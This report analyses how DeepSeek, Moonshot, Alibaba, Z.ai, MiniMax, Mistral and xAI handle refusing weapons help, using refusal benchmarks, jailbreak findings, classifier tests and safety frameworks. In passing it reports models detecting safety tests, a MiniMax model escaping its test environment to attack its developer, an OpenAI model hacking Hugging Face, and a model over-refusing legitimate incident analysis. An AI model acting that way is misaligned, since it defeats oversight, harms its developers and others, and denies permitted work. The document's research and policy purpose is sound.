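The safety commitments DeepSeek had signed by early 2025 did not mention weapons. Its policy now names chemical and biological weapons as a reason to withhold a model. This comes much closer to declaring the norm, but the policy only sets conditions for releasing models and does not promise that they will refuse to help with weapons. The policy has also disappeared from the company's website, which leaves some doubt about how firmly DeepSeek stands behind it.

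DeepSeek's practice has improved more clearly. R1-0528 answered most of Anthropic's weaponization questions, but a year later V4 Pro refused every direct request from FAR.AI. These tests used different prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but V4 Pro also did better than V3.1 on BioTIER. V4 Pro still refused far too few of the technical prompts.

The April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as easy to jailbreak as the R1 models had been in the US government's evaluation. The August version was harder to jailbreak, but anyone running it without guardrails had much weaker protection than users of a guarded API. DeepSeek now says it will study these weaknesses before it releases a model. With R1, it published a safety rating eight months after releasing the weights, when it was too late to withhold them.

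DeepSeek has a mixed record of answering for breaches. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a report that the company had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks, but gave no details of what the evaluation covered. DeepSeek has since gone much further by paying for a public audit that it could not block. In its policy, it also promises to monitor outside research on released models and to accept reports of problems. But it did not respond when the South China Morning Post asked about Concordia's findings, and it had no immediate comment on Fangcun's. The August version improved on the one that FAR.AI had criticised in May, but DeepSeek has not publicly attributed the improvements to that criticism.

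### Why DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek has explained its policy but not its motives, so any account of them is largely inference. 赵 quotes the policy as aiming to manage the risks of open weights while keeping their benefits, and DeepSeek insists that openness is not itself a risk. This suggests that DeepSeek wants to keep publishing its models and needs to show that it can do so responsibly.

The prospect of regulation may explain why DeepSeek wants to show this. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have speculated since R1's release that Beijing will eventually force Chinese developers to close their models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also to "ensure security and controllability". Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Developers therefore have good reason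 to write their own rules before the state writes stricter ones. DeepSeek's promise to test models without filters also addresses the loss of safeguards in open models, a problem TC260 raised in September.

Existing Chinese law explains less of DeepSeek's policy. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. But an introductory note to its English translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" in Chinese AI. The standard also applies to services, while the most demanding parts of DeepSeek's policy concern downloadable weights.

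Foreign customers may matter as much. Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release. Some business users, particularly in Europe, need evidence of safety before they can adopt a model, and the policy seems to be written for them. "Systemic risk" is a term from the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same four risk areas as the policy, except that its version of the second also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia made a point of mentioning that the EU's AI Office had selected it for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. According to ChinaTechNews, organisations subject to the AI Act may still have to run their own tests.

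There is no direct evidence that foreign criticism changed DeepSeek's behaviour, though its staff almost certainly knew of it. Competitors' example may have had more influence. Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model in the month Concordia's report appeared, as Stan notes. According to 刘, OpenAI had said in November that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had put off training its next model until January. When several leading companies publicly slow down for safety, one that says nothing begins to stand out. This resembles the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, but the norm here is that developers should manage severe risks and show how they do it, which is broader than refusing weapons help.

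DeepSeek may have acted out of conviction. No known law obliged it to commission the audit, and the audit's terms left it exposed to embarrassing results. People inside the company may well believe that their models should never help anyone make a weapon. But DeepSeek has so far had to give up little to act on that belief. On Concordia's findings, its own flagship would probably pass through the lowest tier. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek will face that conflict when it builds a model that matches the best closed ones in biology and customers are waiting to download it.

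## Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

In less than two years, DeepSeek went from releasing R1 with weak refusals to paying for a public audit. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have the same regulator and compete for many of the same customers, but not all of them have made the same changes.

### Moonshot's answer to Mindgard

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm models and obtained advice on making biological weapons. Vallance (2026) reported the findings for the BBC on 29 September in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*.

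Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then described the jailbreaks in a blog post on 12 September. According to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. It then opened an internal review and began talks with Mindgard. Vallance quotes the company as calling outside input "a key pillar for building better and safer AI". Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

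Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments and was not among the first signatories of the Alliance's, so its reply to the BBC is the best evidence that it accepts the weapons-refusal norm. It could have said that users are responsible for what they do with an open model, but it investigated, which concedes that something had gone wrong. It also defended itself by saying that its models usually refuse, which is only a defence if they should. However, Moonshot had left a private warning unanswered for more than a month and responded only after the BBC called. Whether it was protecting its reputation or had nobody assigned to read such warnings, it expected the BBC's audience to think that the models should have refused.

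American companies had faced a similar story in April. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, by Dance in the New York Times, reported that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shared conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave weapons-related answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, adds that developers said many of the tests used older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts. Unlike Moonshot in its eventual reply, the American companies disputed how much the breach mattered, but none of the four questioned the rule against helping with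 weapons.

Moonshot's "high refusal rate" is hard to assess because the company has not published the tests behind it. It may be accurate for openly harmful requests, which Kimi K2.6 refused far more often than technical ones in the 2026 benchmarks. The model may also behave better when it detects a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this "evaluation awareness" by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Neo used fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation, so its result may not apply to weapons requests.

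Moonshot had also shown signs of trouble earlier. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from the company Holistic AI, which tested how often several models responded safely to prompts and how well they resisted jailbreaks. The tests covered harmful requests in general.

| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | over 99% | 100% |
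| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |

Holistic AI's jailbreaks were probably mild, since other testers got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's models almost every time. That makes Kimi's 42% look worse. Moonshot can use its review to strengthen its own service and its next model, but it cannot fix the copies of K2.6 that people have already downloaded.

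### What Alibaba's political refusals show

Alibaba's Qwen models are even more widespread. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, from October 2026, says that people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it. According to the research it describes, Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, has "no memory of Tiananmen Square" and will not tolerate Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear Chinese internet users have likened to President Xi.

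If Alibaba can train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen, it can presumably train one to refuse weapons help. This suggests that weak weapons refusals reflect the company's priorities rather than its technical limits.

The effort that goes into political refusals is certainly large. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that Chinese rules require models to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse content that "subverts state power". Technical standards turn these duties into mandatory tests. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what a company must prepare before it can register a model:

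- a safety assessment of more than 100 pages
- a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, covering 31 categories of risk such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination
- a model that can respond appropriately to a bank of sensitive questions, which reportedly contains between 20,000 and 70,000 of them

Alibaba has a lot of practice at this, with 67 registered products and algorithms to DeepSeek's three.

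But political refusals may be easier to build than refusals of help with biological weapons. Forbidden political subjects have names and dates, so a list of terms catches many of them, and a developer probably loses few paying customers if its model avoids too much politics. No such list exists for dangerous biology, because pathogen names appear in both vaccine and weapons research, and a harmless request may differ from a dangerous one by a single technical detail.

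Qwen may be silent about Tiananmen because its training text was mostly censored and contained little about the subject, rather than because it was trained to refuse. Developers can also leave hazardous biology out of the training text, but this would be harder to do without losing ordinary biology.

These objections explain why a model with strict political refusals might still answer a virologist's ambiguous question, but not why it would answer an open request for a weapon, which is as easy to recognise as a question about Tiananmen. Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B refused only 48% of RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts. A fix would not be very expensive, since BioTIER has only a few hundred prompts, far fewer than the question banks that companies already use for politics. Other developers have managed it, including xAI with Grok 4.20.

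MiniMax's results also suggest that it gave biology lower priority than other harms. Its M2 model matched Claude in Holistic AI's test of general harms, so the company evidently knew how to train refusals, but the later M2.7 fell well behind Claude on RefusalBench's openly harmful biology prompts.

So the argument from political refusals is sound for blatant requests but weak for technical ones. The priorities it reveals are partly the state's, since no Chinese regulator is known to require a weapons test comparable to the political one. Alibaba may have nothing against refusing weapons help, but it has put less work into it than into what the regulator checks. A company that had adopted the norm as its own would do that work without being required to.

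### Z.ai after Seoul

Z.ai promised more than Alibaba or Moonshot when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, though trackers disagreed about whether it had published the safety framework they required. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rated Z.ai in a group with xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, well behind the three leading companies. It found major gaps across the group in risk disclosure and in the completeness of safety frameworks. If Z.ai's framework was incomplete, that would help explain why METR did not count it.

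By July, Z.ai had improved somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research built into its products and some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.

The most important step came in August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, more than three months before DeepSeek published its release policy. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks.

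Z.ai seems to have been worried about hacking. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, just above the 83.8% that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored at its launch. Working with universities and security firms, Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

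Z.ai does not appear to have published anything similar about biology. For comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what OpenAI reported for GPT-5. OpenAI tested whether the model could answer long questions about each stage of creating a biological threat, solve practical virology problems and correct errors in laboratory procedures. It tested the version it released and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and readers can see the evidence it used to reach that conclusion.

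MiniMax has also been most open about hacking. Ma reports that the company found its M4 model could break out of a restricted test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and that it strengthened its defences as a result. Publishing such results warns the public, but it also advertises the model's programming skill, which customers pay for. A company gains much less by announcing that its model can explain how to handle dangerous viruses.

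Developers also have a commercial reason to make models that refuse less. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* recounts what happened after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The site's staff asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but it mistook their requests for an attack and refused. They then turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which helped. The episode was good publicity for Z.ai, and it gives other developers a reason to worry about over-refusal. It is weak evidence about weapons help, though, because no defender would need to ask the openly harmful questions that GLM-5 sometimes answered in RefusalBench.

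### What companies test and what they publish

Z.ai's silence on biology could mean that it ran no tests or that it kept the results to itself. The same uncertainty affects almost every Chinese model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the study, gives these figures:

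| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies include Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The study shows that outsiders have had almost nothing to check when a model is released, which is when a result could still affect the decision. The share for recent flagships may well be higher, because the count gives minor variants the same weight as flagships and includes years when few developers anywhere published safety tests. China Economic Review gives no matching figure for American companies, so the study cannot show how unusual the Chinese record is.

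SemiAnalysis's figures measure disclosure, and companies may have tested in private. Some tests certainly took place, since CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers and foreign researchers therefore can't tell from those results which companies did badly.

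Claims about tests inside the companies are harder to judge. Moonshot's "high refusal rate" implies that it has at least tried weapons requests on its own models. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who said that DeepSeek secretly tested for dangerous capabilities before releases. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek ran such tests to the highest current standard at less than one in five, and objects to the secrecy in any case.

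A lack of expertise is no longer a convincing explanation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese AI safety papers grew from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. In July, Concordia also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier model risks. Chinese companies can hire people who know how to run these tests, as DeepSeek did.

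For the weapons-refusal norm, failing to check whether a model gives weapons help is worse than failing to publish the results. A company that never checks shows little concern about the answer. A company that checks privately may care a great deal but fear bad headlines. Still, nobody can hold it to results they haven't seen. Secrecy therefore leaves outsiders to assess the second test, practice, and makes it easy for the company to avoid the fourth.

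The CNAS report recommends that the US government fill this gap by publishing a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The report focuses on American national security, and Remler argues that the most significant risks come from China's political system, while others arise with any capable model that lacks adequate safeguards. Weak refusals of weapons requests are mainly a risk of the second kind, because anyone can exploit them, including people hostile to China.

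That focus affects how the report treats Chinese regulation. Remler calls China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control", citing version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. But version 2.0 also lists the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons, a safety concern that Washington shares.

In a later Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, Remler calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". Remler's example is a DeepSeek model that complied every time CAISI, the US government's testing centre, asked for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests. The result is serious, but it covers only one developer and no weapons requests. In Holistic AI's test, MiniMax's scores and the wide gap between Alibaba's two models suggest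 that Chinese safeguards are uneven.

Pressure to close the gap is growing inside China too. Thorbecke (2026) argues in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. So far, Z.ai and MiniMax have responded mainly on hacking, and Moonshot responded after a call from the BBC. DeepSeek is the only one of these companies known to have paid for a public audit that covers biology.

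## Mistral and xAI

In SecureBio's tests, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused most of the dangerous prompts, but Mistral's models refused only about a tenth of them, a smaller share than the newest DeepSeek and Moonshot models. This does not fit a simple split between China and the West, in which Mistral and xAI would both behave more like OpenAI and Anthropic than like DeepSeek. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments and promised the European Union that they will manage the risk of weapons help, so the gap between the two companies does not come from what they have signed.

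### What Mistral has promised

In the summer of 2025, Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code requires developers to assess the risk that their models will help people make CBRN weapons, so by signing it Mistral formally accepted some responsibility for that risk.

Mistral has published much less about how it does this. The Seoul commitments and the EU code both call for a safety framework, but METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes xAI's and not Mistral's. Mistral may have given the EU a framework privately, since the code calls for a public summary only where one would help reduce the risk. If so, outsiders cannot see how much weapons help a model could give before Mistral would hold it back.

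Mistral's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using its products for purposes such as promoting harmful conspiracy theories or giving medical advice without qualifications. Mistral can suspend people who break the rules. Because a usage policy governs what people do, even an explicit ban on weapons work would not make a model refuse to help with weapons.

In *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral commits to applying principles for preventing child sexual abuse when it develops, deploys and maintains its models. It therefore accepts that developers should prevent some harms whatever the customer wants, but it does not appear to have made a comparable commitment on weapons.

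The behaviour of Mistral's models suggests that this difference matters. Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts. That does not strictly contradict anything Mistral has signed, because neither the Seoul text nor the EU code requires refusals. Mistral could also argue that its models know too little biology to be dangerous, but it would have to publish tests of what they know to make that convincing.

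### The case for letting customers decide

Mistral has argued for leaving safeguards to the businesses that deploy its models, most clearly when it released a safety classifier on 4 August 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says that what counts as harmful depends on the product and its audience. The same content might be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and dangerous on a mental-health platform. Mistral thinks there is no single "correct" list of harms, although most classifiers are trained on a fixed one.

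Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that checks text and images for other systems. The business using it writes its own policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. Shieldstral scores how likely the answer is to be yes, and the business decides what score is high enough to block the message. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* adds that the company does not offer the classifier through its own API, so customers have to run it themselves.

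Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took a similar position on military customers in May. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Defence work makes up 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue. Mensch was talking about governments, not individuals asking a chatbot for weapons help, but in both cases Mistral supplies the technology and leaves the limits to the buyer.

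The argument is reasonable for harms that depend on the setting, but it works less well for weapons. Although a virologist and a teenager may need different answers to a dual-use question, no ordinary product needs a model that will help with an openly stated plan to build a biological weapon. Someone who wants that help will not install a classifier to prevent it. Mistral also runs its own chatbot, so it is the deployer for those users and is responsible for the choice.

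Shieldstral may also be inadequate for customers who do want to block weapons help. Mistral published no results for biology, so LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested Shieldstral and five other open classifiers on 73 research tasks. Forty were legitimate, and 33 looked legitimate but concealed a hazard. LatchBio gave Shieldstral an explicit biosecurity policy, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict.

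At its strictest setting, Shieldstral caught 24% of the threats and blocked more than half of the legitimate work. It got the most tasks right, 40 out of 73, when LatchBio set it so leniently that it approved everything. No setting in between could have worked well, because Shieldstral tended to rate legitimate tasks as more dangerous than threats. It gave its highest danger score to a routine request about salmonella. In a random pair of one threat and one legitimate task, it rated the threat as more dangerous only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

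None of the other classifiers did well either. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but blocked 55% of the legitimate tasks. LatchBio suspects the classifiers react to the names of diseases more than to what a task would produce.

LatchBio's title claims more than the test can show. The 33 threats were disguised, which makes them about the hardest case for a small classifier that reads a request once and cannot use tools to analyse the data. LatchBio did not test undisguised requests for a weapon, and Shieldstral might well catch those. Even so, a business that added Shieldstral to a Mistral model would have little protection against a skilled user with a plausible story.

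### xAI's refusal policy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX and appears as SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. A month later it published a detailed framework.

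xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) has two levels of protection. The first is the "basic refusal policy", under which xAI trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime that could severely harm others. This covers someone who announces a plan to build a weapon, but not someone who asks a precise technical question without giving a reason.

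The second level covers such questions in biology and chemistry. With advice from SecureBio, NIST and others, xAI identified five steps on the way to a weapon: planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and carrying out laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. xAI also required that, before release, a model answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions on a test it had developed with SecureBio. Outsiders could in principle check whether a model met this limit.

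xAI could make exceptions for vetted users, such as safety auditors or large companies under contract, and for information that anyone could easily find. It added no similar filters for radiological and nuclear weapons because it judged that its models added little to the danger, given how strictly governments control the materials. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, covers all four kinds of weapon.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December update, kept most of this. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and differs in several ways:

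| | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic refusal | Clear intent to commit a severely harmful crime | Clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity" |
| Trigger for extra safeguards | A foreseeable risk of mass harm | A prompt that demonstrates intent to develop, use or spread such weapons |
| Restricted steps in biology and chemistry | Five, listed in detail | Not listed |
| Limit on answers to restricted questions | Fewer than one in 20 | No number given |
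| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Risk judged acceptable | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |

The basic policy looks stricter, but xAI probably does not mean it literally, because much ordinary biology is dual-use and the company says it wants to preserve scientific work. The new trigger for extra safeguards is arguably weaker, since a technical question can create a foreseeable risk without showing any intent. xAI still says it will release a model only if the risk is acceptable, but it no longer publishes a number that others could use to judge this. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute counted xAI among the companies with fuller frameworks, but noted that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

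Grok 4.20 answered about a fifth of SecureBio's dangerous prompts in May, when xAI's old limit still applied, and about a third two days after the new framework took effect. These results would have made the old limit hard to defend, but they do not prove that xAI broke it, because xAI's own test used a different, private set of questions. There is also no evidence that the new framework and the higher answer rate are connected.

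### Four refusal rates for Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The model's refusal rates range from 59% to 100%, depending on the test:

| Test | Who ran it | What the prompts are like | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem | xAI | Dangerous biology and chemistry questions | 100% |
| FORTRESS-RN | Scale AI | Radiological and nuclear questions | 97.9% |
| BioUseBench, most severe questions | xAI | No malicious purpose, but could help with a weapon | 90.7% |
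| BioSecBench-Refusal, hazardous tasks | LatchBio | Research tasks that conceal a hazard | 59.2% |

The first three figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The 90.7% covers only the top severity level of an unpublished xAI question set. The questions are dual-use but not disguised. xAI normally ran its biology tests without its production filters, so the figure mostly reflects the model's trained refusals.

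*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents LatchBio's test of whether a model notices a danger that someone has hidden. An agent has to examine the attached data to find the danger, and will miss it if it only looks for alarming words. Grok missed or went along with about four in ten of the hazardous tasks, based on the exact figure in xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier*, published on 1 September 2026. LatchBio's own analysis says only that Grok was the one model to exceed 50% both in refusing hazardous tasks and in carrying out routine ones.

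The two rates are therefore compatible. The filters do not explain the gap, because LatchBio tested the service as customers receive it and nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. The versions tested may have differed, though. LatchBio found that the version of Grok 4.6 available during its analysis did much better than earlier versions, so xAI had evidently kept working on the model.

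A rate of 59.2% is a good result for disguised hazards. In July, LatchBio had reported that GPT-5.5 and an earlier Grok correctly refused fewer than a fifth of these tasks, even when the researchers presented them as part of a biosecurity evaluation. However, some legitimate work was also affected. LatchBio saw no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, but Grok completed only 64.8% of the routine tasks on this one.

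The 100% is the closest of the four figures to a measure of the weapons-refusal norm, and it is consistent with RefusalBench, where Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful prompt. The 59.2% reflects skill at detecting deception as much as willingness to refuse, since a developer fully committed to the norm could still build a model that a careful liar can fool.

### What the law requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. The Act's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed all three, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. No major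 Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names CBRN weapons as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They have to consider whether a model would make such a weapon much easier to design, acquire or use, or make an attack much worse. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, report to the EU's AI Office, and withhold the model if the risk is too high.

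The code does not require a model to refuse. It lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a safety measure, alongside filters, restricted access and tools that help other companies reduce the risk. Mistral could present Shieldstral as one of these tools. But if a model could give real help with a weapon, its developer would need an effective way to contain the danger, and a company that publishes its model's weights has few options besides trained refusals.

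The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, they must also publish transparency reports and can face civil penalties. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Such help counts only if it contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

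SB 53 does not require refusals either. A company must say how it manages the risk and then do what it said. Mistral is probably too small for the law's main duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but xAI accepts that it is covered. In December 2025, xAI responded to the law by replacing its August definition of a catastrophe (more than 100 deaths) with the legal one.

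A law that punishes companies for breaking their commitments may also discourage them from making precise ones. If xAI had kept its one-in-20 limit, a single bad test result could have put it in breach of its own framework. That may be why xAI removed the number, though its reason isn't known. The model card still says that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge, but readers can't check this because the current framework gives no figures.

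### The four tests

Whether a company is Western is a much better predictor of which commitments it has signed than of how its model behaves. Mistral Large 3 did no better than DeepSeek V3.2 on RefusalBench's openly harmful requests.

Mistral declares the norm only indirectly, by signing a code that treats weapons help as a risk to manage, and its models do not follow the norm when asked directly for such help. After release, Mistral leaves safeguards to its customers, and the classifier it offers them is weak against disguised threats. Mistral has had at least one public warning, in May 2025, when Euronews reported that an American AI security company had obtained dangerous chemical-weapons advice from two Mistral models (Davies, 2025). That company has an interest in finding such faults, but whatever Mistral did in response, the three Mistral models that SecureBio tested a year later still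 ranked near the bottom. Mistral seems to believe that others should enforce the norm, rather than to reject the norm itself.

xAI declares the norm explicitly and its model refuses open requests reliably. It still weighs the costs, however. It considers the risk from refusing legitimate work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", a comparison that nobody would make about an act they found unthinkable. In its own jailbreak tests, which cover harmful requests in general, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in between 0.04% and 3.9% of attempts. Those figures come from the company alone, and its filters for biological and chemical weapons run only on some of the products that offer the model.

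xAI has the more complicated record on answering for breaches. It published a framework soon after critics noticed that Grok 4 had no safety report, and its model card includes a jailbreak result that had worsened since Grok 4.5. But as California's governor signed SB 53, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported in The Information that the company had violated its own rules. A former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*. One of those concerns was that Grok might help to spread information about weapons of mass destruction, as Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reports. Kim left in September 2025, so even if a court accepts the allegation, it would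 concern the company that built Grok 4 and not necessarily the one that built Grok 4.6.

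## Industry bodies that share biosafety practice

A developer that wants its models to refuse weapons help has to know which technical questions are dangerous, how to test whether a model answers them, and what tricks users will try. Anthropic and OpenAI have learned much of this at their own expense. Mistral or Moonshot could learn it from published papers, shared tests or private exchanges between companies, but the main industry body for private exchanges has only American members.

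### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a nonprofit that focuses on severe risks, including CBRN weapons, and does not lobby. Its members fund it and have representatives on its board. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members when he testified to the US Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). The news list on the Forum's *Publications* page showed no new member by September. None of the six is Chinese or small, and neither Mistral nor xAI is a member.

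The Forum's *Membership* page does not list nationality as a condition of entry. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and have a safety review that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum and taking part in its work for at least three years.

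Under the FMF's generous definition, a general-purpose model is "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Clark put DeepSeek's R1 models about six months behind the American frontier, which would have been close enough to meet that definition. DeepSeek also meets more of the other membership conditions than it did in 2025, because it has paid for a public audit and written a policy that lets it halt a release. It has taken that policy off its website, however. xAI has published a framework and might qualify too. Mistral would probably have to publish one first.

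None of the Frontier Model Forum's membership conditions requires a member's models to refuse weapons help, and membership is a poor guide to whether they do. Meta released Llama 3.3 after it joined, and the model consistently refused only about 11% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts. In May 2026, Grok 4.20, whose developer is not a member, refused 80%, more than any OpenAI or Google model then in the comparison.

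### What members share, and what anyone can read

The FMF publishes its briefs openly. In December 2024 it released a taxonomy of the biological safety evaluations a developer can run. In 2025 it added a scheme for reporting the results, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), and a taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. One brief from July 2026 covers testing for CBRN risks in several languages, and another covers AI agents that use biological tools. A developer starting from nothing could get a vocabulary and a checklist from these papers, but it would still need test questions and people who can judge the answers.

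Members get more. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page divides into three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, including any that could help someone develop CBRN weapons

By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing those responses. DeepSeek and Z.ai could benefit from this material, because their models recognise openly hostile requests much better than dangerous technical ones.

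*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a forum comment, points out that sharing is voluntary and the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member that withheld a dangerous finding would break any rule. In its February update, the FMF said it would try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". As of September, there was no result on its news list.

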